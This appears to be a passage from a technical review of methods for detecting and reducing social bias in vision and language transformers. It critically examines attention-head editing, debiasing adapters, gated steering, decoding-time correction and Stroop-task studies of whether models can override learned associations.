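Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head in a standard vision transformer that looks like an ideal target for such a correction. Hospitals often stamp text in the corner of a chest X-ray, and a model may learn to use this text instead of the lungs. The head attended to the corner at least twice as much as to the centre in 123 of 200 X-rays. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

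They then switched the head off in a model trained to diagnose chest conditions. Its diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the X-rays where the head had attended to the corner and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. If the heads had been passing on misleading information from the text, diagnoses in the first group should have changed more often.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information and that tests of a model's answers cannot detect the problem. Another possibility is that the diagnostic model made little use of the text. The painting experiment shows that the text attracts the head's attention but doesn't show that it influences the diagnosis. Comparing the model's diagnoses with and without the text would help settle this. The researchers also chose the two additional heads because those heads concentrated their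 attention on few patches, which doesn't show that the patches contained text. Locate-Then-Correct avoids this difficulty by selecting heads for what they contribute to the answer.

### What group labels make possible

Waterbirds labels both the bird and the background in every image, so researchers can pick out the images in which the two conflict and compare the model's right and wrong answers. DiffHeads also compares good and bad answers, but those are free text and differ in length and wording. CLIP's answers all come from the same list, so these differences cannot distort the search.

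The labels also make the results easier to judge. Every Waterbirds image has a correct answer, so broken output cannot be mistaken for fairness, as it might have been with DiffHeads. An edit that damages the model lowers worst-group accuracy, as happened when Yeo and colleagues edited random heads. Measures based only on the gap between groups could miss this damage.

An older approach uses group labels to train the attention mechanism from the start. In *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention*, Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to recognise grey hair without relying on gender. They first trained a separate model to recognise gender well and hair colour badly. They used it to find the three patches in each photograph that revealed most about gender, such as those showing eye shadow, and altered those patches. They then trained the final model on the original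 and altered photographs, with a penalty for attending to the two versions differently.

Accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.0%, and the average difference in error rates between men and women fell from 0.276 to 0.256. Without the attention penalty, the difference was 0.293, higher than with ordinary training. Masking the patches to which the gender model attended most also increased the difference, to 0.288, another sign that attention weights alone are a poor guide to what a model uses. *FairViT* (2024) presents a later training method and reports better accuracy than earlier work of this kind.

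Locate-Then-Correct needs few labels, since only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images used to select heads show a bird against the wrong background. Yeo and colleagues also tried replacing the true background labels with CLIP's predictions. This lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 61.8% in ViT-B/16 but raised it slightly in the two larger models. For gender, CLIP's predictions were 99% accurate, and the results were the same as with true labels.

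Guessing the labels still requires someone to know which feature is misleading. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) removes this requirement by splitting a classifier's internal vectors into concepts and using gradients to rank those most likely to mislead it. The method requires each image's correct class but not its group. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared corrections for unknown biases on UrbanCars, another image test with misleading features. Most had lower worst-group accuracy than a simple classifier trained on the same CLIP vectors without debiasing.

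## Added modules: adapters, gates and bias detectors

Masking, projection and reweighting all change something the model already computes, whereas an added module is a separate part that a user can switch off to return to the unedited model. In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) show why this is useful with the example of a search engine, which should ignore gender when someone searches for "how to become CEO?" but needs to take it into account for "earliest pregnancy symptoms".

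The early modules either applied the same correction to every input or left a person to choose when and how strongly to apply it. Several newer ones include a detector that controls this while the model runs.

### Debiasing adapters

An adapter is a small trainable network inserted into a frozen model. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, used adapters to reduce bias in a method called ADELE. The software package that Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) present in *FairLangProc* includes this method, and they write each adapter as

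output = U g(D h) + r

Here h is the vector inside a layer, D is a matrix that compresses h to a shorter vector, g is a simple nonlinear function, U is a matrix that expands the result to the original length, and r is the layer's residual, which bypasses the adapter. If h has 768 numbers and the short vector has 48, D and U together contain about 74,000 trainable numbers, compared with about 590,000 in a full 768 by 768 matrix.

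The adapter learns by predicting words in text prepared with counterfactual data augmentation. "The nurse said she was tired" appears alongside "The nurse said he was tired", so "nurse" no longer helps to predict the pronoun. This weakens the link between gender and occupation, but gender still helps to predict other words. In "The nurse lost her keys because she was late", "her" still predicts "she", and in the swapped copy "his" still predicts "he". Pérez-Peralta and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the training forces the model to discard the sensitive attribute.

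Lauscher and colleagues found that ADELE stayed fair after large-scale training on another task when they gave that task its own adapter. Kumar and colleagues point out that the task adapter sits on top of the debiasing adapter and learns from its output, so the two can't be trained separately and combined later.

In their own method, a task adapter and a debiasing adapter receive the same input and learn independently. The task adapter learns, for example, to predict a person's occupation from a biography. The debiasing adapter learns to hide the person's gender from a classifier trained to predict it from the model's vectors. Training updates the classifier as usual but reverses the sign of the gradient before it reaches the adapter, so the adapter's updates make gender harder to predict.

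A fusion layer then combines the two outputs using attention weights, as an attention head combines value vectors. In an invented example, the task adapter's output has a gender component of +0.3 and the debiasing adapter's has −0.7. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3, respectively, cancel these components, since 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Kumar and colleagues freeze both adapters and train the fusion layer on the sum of the task loss and the debiasing loss.

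They tested this on about 430,000 biographies without names or pronouns and on 62,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. A separate program had guessed the race of each tweet's author from dialect. The table gives task accuracy, then how often a newly trained classifier could recover gender or race from BERT's vectors. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training | Occupation / gender recovered | Hate speech / race recovered |
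|---|---|---|
| Whole model, task only | 85.1 / 67.2 | 84.8 / 95.9 |
| Whole model, task and debiasing | 84.2 / 58.4 | 84.2 / 73.0 |
| One adapter, task and debiasing | 84.4 / 60.9 | 83.3 / 78.0 |
| Separate adapters with fusion | 84.9 / 58.9 | 84.8 / 73.5 |

The separate adapters hid gender and race almost as well as retraining the whole model did, while training 25 million parameters instead of 113 million. They did not hide either completely, and race was still fairly easy to recover. The test also measures what a classifier can find in the vectors, which may differ from what the model uses, as D'Souza's probes suggested.

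Separate modules can also treat several biases at once. *MAFIA* (2024) trains one adapter for each kind of bias, using text with swapped group words, and then fuses the adapters. FairLangProc includes a related method that stores each correction as a sparse set of changes to the model's weights, so a user can add the changes for gender, religion or both.

### Setting the strength of a correction

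Switching an adapter on or off gives the user only two choices. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, added a continuous setting. Their module, ConGater, has about the same size as an ordinary adapter but produces a gate for every number in the layer's vector and multiplies the two:

output = h ⊙ g

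g = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eˣ)

The module computes x from h with a small network, and the user chooses the sensitivity ω between 0 and 1. At ω = 0, every gate equals 1 and the vector passes through unchanged. At ω = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary sigmoid function, which is close to 0 when x is strongly negative and close to 1 when x is strongly positive.

| x | ω = 0 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
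| −2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The gate can shrink a number but can't reverse its sign or add anything new. It works well if gender and task information are mostly in separate numbers, but less well if the same numbers carry both. Masoudian and colleagues suspect this overlap is why accuracy fell more in the smallest of their three models.

In each round of training, they first set ω to 0 and train on the task alone. They then set ω to 1, freeze the task parameters and train the gates on the sum of the task loss and a bias loss. For classification, the bias loss uses the same gradient reversal that Kumar and colleagues used. Training never uses values of ω between 0 and 1, so it was not obvious that intermediate settings would work.

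As ω increased, attributes became steadily harder to recover from BERT's vectors. At ω = 1, a classifier recovered gender from the biographies 58.7% of the time, compared with 67.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, and task accuracy was slightly higher (85.0% versus 84.6%). For race in the hate speech data, recovery fell from 92.9% to 67.5% with no change in task accuracy.

The setting mattered more in a search test, where debiasing made the results less relevant. The test has 215 queries for which neutral results are desirable. Relevance is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, so a query whose first relevant result is in third place scores 1/3. Neutrality depends on the gendered words in the top ten results, and 1 is the best score. The last two rows show models that Masoudian and colleagues trained separately with a weak or strong penalty for non-neutral results.

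| Model | Relevance | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| ConGater, ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Fine-tuned, weak penalty | 0.183 | 0.943 |
| Fine-tuned, strong penalty | 0.079 | 0.972 |

At the highest level of neutrality, ConGater's results were more than twice as relevant as those of the fine-tuned model, but 28% less relevant than without a correction. More than half of that loss came between ω = 0.8 and ω = 1, so an operator might well stop at 0.8. One trained module covers the whole range, whereas fine-tuning needs a new model for each level of neutrality. ConGater does not set ω automatically, so someone has to recognise that the search about becoming a CEO needs a high value and the search about pregnancy a low one.

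### FairSteer's detector and steering vector

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear classifier to detect signs of bias in a layer's output, and adds a steering vector to the whole output only when it detects them. Inference-time intervention, described earlier, adds a steering vector to selected attention heads for every input.

The classifier reads h, the model's internal vector at the last token, and calculates

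p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. In a preliminary analysis of six language models, such classifiers separated biased from unbiased cases with more than 90% accuracy in the middle layers.

The steering vector v comes from pairs of biased and unbiased prompts. Li and colleagues record the vectors for both prompts in each pair, take the differences and average them. The correction is then

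h′ = h + v if p is above 0.5, and h′ = h otherwise

Suppose each vector has two numbers. In one pair, the unbiased prompt gives (1, 2) and the biased one (2, 1.5), a difference of (−1, 0.5). A second pair has a difference of (−0.6, 0.7), so v is (−0.8, 0.6). If w is (1, −1) and b is 0, an input with h = (2, 1) gets p = 0.73, and the correction moves it to (1.2, 1.6), where p is 0.40. An input with h = (1, 2) gets p = 0.27 and stays as it is.

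Li and colleagues evaluated FairSteer on question answering, on inputs that differ only in the group they mention, and on open-ended writing, and report that it did better than earlier methods. It doesn't change the model's weights, and both the classifier and the vector take little computation to produce. But it applies the same vector to every input the classifier flags, so a question about age and a question about religion get the same correction unless someone builds a separate vector for each.

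*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies conditional correction to masking. The method detects which neurons are active in the current context and masks them reversibly while the model generates text. The model can then still use those neurons when the conversation turns to another subject, which permanent removal would prevent.

### Most alarms may be false

How far a user can trust a bias detector's alarms depends on how common bias is. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are biased, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of the biased outputs and 90% of the others. It would flag 90 biased outputs and 990 unbiased ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

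| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 biased outputs | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 other outputs | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. On a test set where half of the examples are biased, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at a bias rate of 1%, the detector would have to correctly classify more than 99% of the unbiased outputs.

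The detector still has some use because it leaves 8,910 harmless outputs alone, whereas an always-on correction would change all 9,900. Whether the 990 false alarms matter depends on what the correction does to a harmless answer. A small steering vector might make no noticeable difference, but masking a head or forcing a rewrite could do real damage.

Checking every word makes unnecessary corrections more likely. If a detector has a 10% chance of a false alarm at each word and the errors are independent, a harmless 20-word passage has an 88% chance of at least one unnecessary correction. Real errors are probably not independent, since a passage about nurses may trigger the detector repeatedly and a recipe may not trigger it at all.

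### A detector that recognises the test

A detector can also reach high accuracy on a benchmark by relying on the benchmark's format instead of signs of bias. Ambiguous BBQ questions, for example, are shorter than disambiguated ones. Suppose a researcher trains a detector on 1,000 biased answers, 900 of them to ambiguous questions, and 1,000 unbiased answers, 900 of them to disambiguated questions. A detector that uses only question length will be right about 90% of the time.

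Such a detector would be unpredictable in ordinary use. It might fire on any short question, or only on multiple-choice questions. The steering vector can have the same fault. If the biased prompts are shorter than the unbiased ones, the average difference between them will partly represent length. Alam's audit of DiffHeads and D'Souza's test of a probe on GPT-2's initial word vectors show that this worry is realistic.

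The usual evaluation would not reveal the problem and might even give a better result because of it. A detector that fires on every BBQ question and never on a maths problem will lower the BBQ bias score and leave the maths score unchanged. The stable maths score shows only that the module was off, but it could be mistaken for evidence of a precise correction. Harmless questions that resemble biased ones are a better test, such as a BBQ question whose answer is clear from the text, or a question in BBQ's format about two brands of phone. A researcher can also train the detector on multiple-choice questions and test it on open-ended replies.

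### An adapter triggered by known stereotypes

*Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with 3,953 gender stereotypes rather than training a detector on answers to a bias test. The stereotypes come from two existing datasets, and a language model rewrote them as short general statements. Each is paired with a second statement. For the stereotype that women lack technical competence, the second statement defines technical competence in terms of individual skills.

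A small text encoder turns each request into a vector and compares it with the vectors of all the stereotypes. If the highest cosine similarity is at least 0.60, the system switches on a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two small trained matrices to the model's frozen weight matrices. Otherwise the original model answers. The trigger depends only on the topic of the request, not on whether the model was about to give a biased answer, so a request to summarise a book about women in engineering might switch on the adapter as easily as a question that invites a stereotype.

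To train the adapter, Lan and colleagues collect neutral replies to neutral tasks and calculate the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of a reply under three conditions. The model sees the task alone (p₀), the task with a stereotype added (pₛ), or the task with the fair statement added (p_f). The loss is

loss = −log p₀(reply) + λ₁ KL(pₛ ‖ p₀) + λ₂ KL(pₛ ‖ p_f)

averaged over the words and stereotypes. The first term keeps the neutral reply likely. The second makes the model's predictions with the stereotype resemble its predictions without it, and the third makes them resemble its predictions with the fair statement. During each update, p₀ in the second term and p_f in the third stay fixed, so that the predictions made with the stereotype have to move.

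The second term mattered most. Removing it cut Phi-4-mini's average improvement over eight bias and accuracy measures from 22.9% to 2.4%, while removing the third term cut it to 18.3%. But these two terms directly teach the model to ignore stereotypes written into the prompt. When a user asks for a story about a nurse, the prompt contains no stereotype, and the association comes from the model itself. The adapter may weaken that association too, because the same weights are involved, but only the first term trains the model on prompts without a stereotype.

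The table gives each score on the tests' gender questions before and after the correction. The ideal score is 0 for BBQ bias and 50 for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

| Measure | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias, ambiguous | −1.59 → −0.46 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 1.55 → 0.71 |
| BBQ bias, disambiguated | 1.18 → 0.58 | −1.62 → −1.07 | 3.26 → 2.59 |
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous | 92.4 → 89.5 | 91.5 → 91.7 | 75.0 → 77.0 |
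| BBQ accuracy, disambiguated | 89.4 → 90.1 | 86.6 → 86.8 | 81.2 → 82.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 59.1 → 55.6 | 57.5 → 56.3 | 63.4 → 59.4 |
| StereoSet | 67.5 → 64.4 | 67.5 → 67.0 | 70.7 → 68.1 |

Every bias score moved towards its ideal, but most of the changes are small. The BBQ bias was already close to zero, so the 71% reduction in Phi-4-mini is about one point. Almost all the CrowS-Pairs scores are multiples of 1/320, which suggests the test used 320 pairs. If so, the improvement in Qwen3 comes from four pairs. Accuracy on disambiguated questions stayed stable, which is encouraging because these are harmless questions about gender where an unnecessary correction could do damage.

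Lan and colleagues also ran Phi-4-mini with the adapter always on, which gives the clearest evidence for the trigger.

| Test | Original | Always on | With trigger | Share of inputs that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 61.3 | 57.5 | 61.6 | 0.96% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 0.96% |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 77.2 | 69.2 | 76.9 | 9.25% |

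The adapter alone lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and the trigger prevented nearly all of this loss. The PIQA figures are consistent with each other. The trigger fired on 9.25% of inputs, and if these were typical of the test, the adapter's 7.9-point loss on them would lower the overall score by about 0.7 points. The actual loss was 0.2 points.

Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.9%. The trigger uses the same encoder and threshold for every model, so it should have fired on about 1% of the problems. Even if the adapter had made every one of those answers wrong, accuracy could have fallen by only about one point. Some other difference between the two runs must explain the rest.

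Phi-4-mini's CrowS-Pairs score fell further when the adapter's threshold was stricter. With a threshold of 0.55, the adapter was active for 96.9% of the inputs, but the score fell only from 59.1 to 58.1. With a threshold of 0.60, which can only make the adapter less active, it fell to 55.6. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that broader intervention is not necessarily more effective. But if the adapter removes bias, it is strange that switching it off for some sentences should remove more.

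The scoring may be responsible. In each CrowS-Pairs pair, the more stereotypical sentence is likely to be closer to the stored stereotypes, and so more likely to turn on the adapter. Suppose the stereotypical sentence has a log-probability of −40 and the other −41, and the adapter lowers any log-probability by 2. If the adapter is on for both sentences, the scores become −42 and −43, and the stereotypical sentence still scores higher. If it is on only for the stereotypical sentence, the scores become −42 and −41, and the other sentence scores higher, even though the adapter would lower either score by the same amount. This could have happened only if the system checked each sentence separately. Using the same adapter setting for both sentences in a pair would rule it out.

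One of the paper's examples also shows how hard it is to say what needs correcting. In it, Leah and Mark have contributed equally to a company, and a reporter asks which of them was the visionary leader. The original model credits Leah with "visionary leadership in product development" and Mark with attention to strategy and operations. With the adapter, the model describes both as equal contributors to vision and execution. The new answer fits the prompt better, but the original answer hardly followed the stereotype of the male leader.

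### A gate for each part of an image

A vision-language model turns a picture into a series of vectors, called visual tokens, and passes them to a language model. A few of these tokens may show a face while most show clothes or background. *GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects each token separately, using a gate that measures how much the token varies with race or gender.

They use 480 photographs in which the same person appears with different perceived races and genders while everything else stays fixed. As in ROBIN, the differences between the versions give a bias subspace, here with four directions for five racial groups and one for gender. For each new token, the system measures the length b of its component in that subspace and compares it with the median and standard deviation for the original photographs:

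z = (b − median) / standard deviation

g = 0.3 + 0.7 / (1 + e^(−5z))

A token at the median gets a gate of 0.65, one a standard deviation above it gets 0.995, and one a standard deviation below it gets 0.305. The lowest possible value is 0.3, so the gate can weaken the correction but never remove it. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the median comes from vectors averaged over a whole image, while the gate is computed for single tokens, which may vary much more.

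The correction rotates the token's vector towards the direction it would have without its bias component. The angle depends on g and on an overall strength α that the operator chooses. Rotation keeps the vector's length the same, whereas ROBIN's subtraction shortens it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the method on four models using three bias tests, each with an ideal score of zero. In the first, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the salary or education of the person in a picture, and the score measures how much the distribution of answers differs between races. In the second, it chooses which of two versions of the same person, shown with different races, has the higher income. The third measures the gap between men and women when the model classifies people as nurses or doctors.

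| Model | Salary or education (× 1,000) | Higher income | Nurse or doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 25.8 → 16.9 | 0.243 → 0.096 | 0.425 → 0.125 |
| LLaVA 1.6 Vicuna 7B | 8.7 → 1.4 | 0 before the edit | 0.600 → 0.025 |
| LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 8.5 | 0 before the edit | 0.625 → 0.050 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 14.7 → 5.1 | 0.368 → 0.154 | 0.400 → 0.175 |

Accuracy on a general test of 1,500 questions about images stayed within 0.6 points of the original. LEACE, an older method that removes information about a group from vectors with the smallest possible linear change, lowered average bias in Pixtral by 71%, compared with 55% for GGSS. The abstract's claim that GGSS had the lowest average bias on all four models therefore doesn't hold against every method in the paper. LEACE was less consistent than GGSS, though, and lowered average bias in Qwen3-VL by only 26%.

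To measure the gate's contribution, the researchers set it to 1 for every token in Qwen3-VL. The correction then reduced bias on a salary question by 61.7%, compared with 83.5% when the gate was active. The gate's benefit depends heavily on the two constants in its formula, the floor of 0.3 and the sharpness of 5. Of the twelve combinations the researchers tried, the one they adopted scored best, at 2.4 (lower is better). The others scored between 4.1 and 11.0, and five did worse than having no gate (5.6). Simple subtraction without a gate scored 4.3, better than all but two of the gated versions.

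Better evidence comes from adding the same gate to LEACE.

| Reduction in average bias | Pixtral | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA Mistral | LLaVA Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 70.6% | 26.4% | 51.5% | 45.4% |
| LEACE with the gate | 72.2% | 30.8% | 66.9% | 83.9% |

The gate helped in every model, a lot in two and slightly in the others. These figures are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because the researchers chose the overall strength for each method and model using the same tests they report. When they chose GGSS's strength using one set of people and tested it on another, bias still fell every time.

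The correction strength that reduces bias most also makes the model much worse at reporting the race of a person in a close-up photograph. In Qwen3-VL, a strength of α = 0.5 kept race recognition within four points of the original and achieved 55% of that reduction in bias on the multiple-choice test. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate strength, or no correction, for tasks that need the information, such as clinical documentation. The gate can't adjust the strength to the task because its only input is the image, not the user's request.

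### Asking the model about every word

*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Ur Raheem, 2026) uses Bias Guard in a system that needs only a model's text interface, not access to its internals, so it also suits commercial models. The model proposes one word at a time, and the system prompts the same model to answer yes or no to whether the word "could reinforce any stereotype in this context". If the answer is yes, the system starts a slower correction; otherwise it keeps the word.

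In one version of the correction, a second model scores the word for fairness. If the score is too low, the second model writes a criticism and the first model proposes a replacement. In another version, the second model picks the best of several candidate words. In the third, the first model checks its own word against a list of eight principles.

The gate is meant to save computation, since most words can't carry a stereotype. Generating a word takes one pass through the model and the yes-or-no question takes another. If the correction takes c extra passes and the gate fires on a share φ of words, the average is

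passes per word = 2 + φc

Without a gate, it is 1 + c. Ur Raheem measured φ on ten prompts, with 20 words written for each. The table applies the formula to a correction that takes six extra passes.

| Model | Gate fires on | Passes per word with gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.5% | 2.39 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 2.78 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.5% | 3.17 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95.5% | 7.73 | 7 |

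With Gemma 3, the gate adds more passes than it saves, because the model outputs "yes" for nearly every word. The gate saves passes only if φ is below 1 − 1/c, which is 83% in this example. The limit falls to 50% for a correction with two extra passes and to zero for a correction with one.

The measurements for GPT-4o-mini show why this matters. The table counts passes per word for the model that writes the text and the model that judges it, first without the gate and then with it.

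| Correction | Writing model | Judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several candidates | 3.00 → 2.39 | 1.65 → 0.19 |
| Criticism and revision | 1.08 → 2.21 | 1.15 → 0.51 |
| Check against principles | 2.65 → 2.72 | 1.40 → 0.32 |

With criticism and revision, the gate doubled the writing model's work, because that method already stops as soon as the judge approves a word and so rarely needs a second attempt. The gate did reduce calls to the judge, which would help if the judge needed more computation than the writing model. With the best of several candidates, the gate's saving would disappear in software that can read the model's probabilities directly, since a single pass provides all the candidates. The writing model would need one pass without the gate and two with it.

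Without the gate, criticism and revision raised GPT-4o-mini's average fairness score on the ten prompts from 0.46 to about 0.64, on a scale where 1 is completely fair. The gated versions scored between the original model and the full corrections, which suggests that the gate let through some words the judge would have rejected. Word-by-word correction made the smaller models' text much less fluent.

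GPT-4o-mini both guides the correction and assigns the scores, so the evaluation is circular, as it was for SEAT and DiffHeads. In one example, the prompt describes a new lead surgeon walking into an operating room, where all the nurses immediately look to someone. The original model continued with "him" and scored 0.30, while versions with "her" or "them" scored 1.00. Nothing in the prompt indicates the surgeon's gender, so "her" is as much a guess as "him". A system that always replaced "him" with "her" would get full marks here while introducing a new gender pattern.

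Ur Raheem describes GPT-4o-mini and Qwen as well calibrated because the gate seldom fires with them, but a low rate doesn't show that it fires on the right words. With GPT-4o-mini, it fired on 26 of 200 words (13%), all in continuations of prompts written to provoke stereotypes. Labeling those 200 words by hand would show how many of the 26 alarms were correct and how many stereotypes the gate missed. Ordinary text would need labeling too, because stereotypes are rarer there and a larger share of the alarms is likely to be false.

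## Proposals for a general control module and evidence from conflict tasks

The modules described so far each target particular biases or kinds of input. A more ambitious proposal is to give transformers a general controller that overrides any association unsuited to the task. The argument for it draws on dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). People pick up stereotypes automatically and sometimes override them through deliberate thought. The argument is that transformers also learn associations from repeated pairings but have no part designed to override them, so engineers should add one. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) uses this framework and describes language models as System 1 machines by design.

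The premise about people is not fully settled. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, explain that researchers traditionally interpreted results from the Implicit Association Test, a timed word-sorting task, as unconscious attitudes. A newer view is that the results reflect how often people have encountered two ideas together, regardless of what they believe about them. This view makes human associations look more like a language model's, but it doesn't explain how people override them.

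The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Training produced an attention head in GPT-2 that matters for both copying digits and completing web addresses, though nobody designed it to do either. Training might also produce something that overrides associations. Tests in which a strong association conflicts with the instructions can show whether it has.

### The Stroop task

In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue ink and has to answer "blue". Reading is the stronger habit, so people take longer when the word and the ink colour don't match. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a classic computer model of this conflict, with one pathway for reading words and a weaker one for naming colours. A separate group of units, which represents the prefrontal cortex, keeps the current task active and sends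 extra activity into the colour pathway so that it can determine the answer.

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to large language models, showing them pictures of word lists and asking them to name the ink colours. They write in the abstract of the version published in June 2026, reprinted by Neuroscience News, that transformers "lack an explicit architecture for the executive control of attention". According to PNAS Nexus' summary, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o got 91% right on mismatched lists of five words, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. People remain accurate on long lists.

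A long list also tests whether a model can keep its place, which has little to do with overriding a habit. But in lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to almost zero. A model that had only lost its place should still have named some colours correctly by chance, so these models were probably reading the words. Lists of 40 neutral words, such as "house" in red ink, would show how much of the decline comes from length.

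In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, without instructions. It identified the Stroop task but named only seven of the ten colours correctly.

Patel and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The study's first version dates from March 2025, and newer models have since superseded all three. The results apply to those models and can't establish a permanent limit of transformers.

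A newer test gave more mixed results. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a text version of the Stroop task on 54 open models and compared the results with existing human data. A written colour label replaced the ink, and the model had to report the label and ignore the word.

| | People | Average of 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when word and colour match | 97.6% | 92.6% |
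| Accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Answered with the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |

Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 32 percentage points more than it lowered people's. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was 4.3 points (interval −3.1 to 14.2), and six of the nine did not show a larger drop than people. These larger models also gave the word as their answer more often than people did, but by 8.9 points instead of 33.

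Size may not be the reason, because Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across all the models. Their large models also had mixed results on tests of restraint. None of the nine ever responded when it should have held back in a go/no-go task, whereas people did so 21% of the time. In a flanker task, where the model must report the middle symbol and ignore its neighbours, the large models did worse than people by 10 points and the models overall by 6.5 points, although neither figure is precise.

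CogBattery doesn't refute the result for long lists, since its models answered one item at a time. Its text format also removes part of the original conflict, because a person has to choose between reading the word and seeing its colour, while the model reads both the word and the colour label. Unlike the models, people did the original task under time pressure. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results aren't direct evidence about newer versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini.

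### A learned feature that reduces Stroop errors

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked inside a model for something that helps it handle conflict between a colour word's meaning and its ink colour. Each picture contained two colour words, and the model had to name both ink colours. People tend to handle a mismatched word better just after another mismatched word, and 12 of 13 vision-language models showed the same pattern. The exception, a 72-billion-parameter model, got every item right, as did a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The task was probably too easy for them.

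Hu then split the internal activity of InternVL 3.5 4B into features and found a group in layers 24 and 25 that was more active after a first word that didn't match its colour. Setting this group to zero raised errors on a mismatched second word from 2.5% to 20.8% when the first word was also mismatched, and from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word matched. Performance on matching words hardly changed.

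This is evidence that overriding doesn't require a designed part, but it doesn't prove that the model has a general controller. A model that has lost some of its ability to see colours can still get matching words right by reading them, so many kinds of damage would cause errors mainly on mismatched words. After the edit, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which it had never done before. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, and Hu reports no comparison with removing the same number of randomly chosen features.

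Even a clear result on the Stroop task would not establish that a control module can correct stereotypes. The Stroop instructions specify what to ignore, and the picture shows the correct answer. A model writing a story about a nurse is not told that gender is irrelevant, and the prompt does not supply a correct pronoun. A controller for bias must therefore identify which associations to override, as well as override them.

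### Associations, definitions and categories

Abramski and colleagues looked at whether more deliberate kinds of knowledge contain less bias. They built three word networks each for people, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the same set of about 12,000 words. In each set, the first network connects "doctor" to words that come to mind, such as "hospital". The second connects it to the words in its definition, and the third to related categories, such as "physician" and "neurologist". They treat the first network as a stand-in for System 1 and the other two as stand-ins for System 2.

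To measure bias, they activated a word such as "woman" and let the activation spread along the links. At every step, each word kept half of its activation and passed on the rest. In their example, 0.2 units reach "doctor" from "woman" and 0.3 from "man", which indicates a stronger association between doctors and men. The full test used five pairs of gendered words and 172 words linked to stereotypes about character, careers, professions, and arts and sciences.

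For all four topics, the stereotypes in the human networks were stronger in free associations than in definitions and categories. The two models showed no such consistent pattern. In Llama's definitions, for example, professions of every kind were associated more with men, and character traits of every kind more with women. The models also confused categories with associations. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which has none, they were likely to answer "table".

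However, the human definitions and categories come from WordNet, a reference database, while thousands of volunteers supplied the free associations. The models produced all three kinds of data from prompts. The lower bias in the "human" System 2 networks may therefore reflect how lexicographers write definitions rather than how an ordinary person overrides a stereotype. The category network isn't neutral either, since it linked even stereotypically female words more strongly to men. Abramski and colleagues suggest this is because "man" can also mean humankind.

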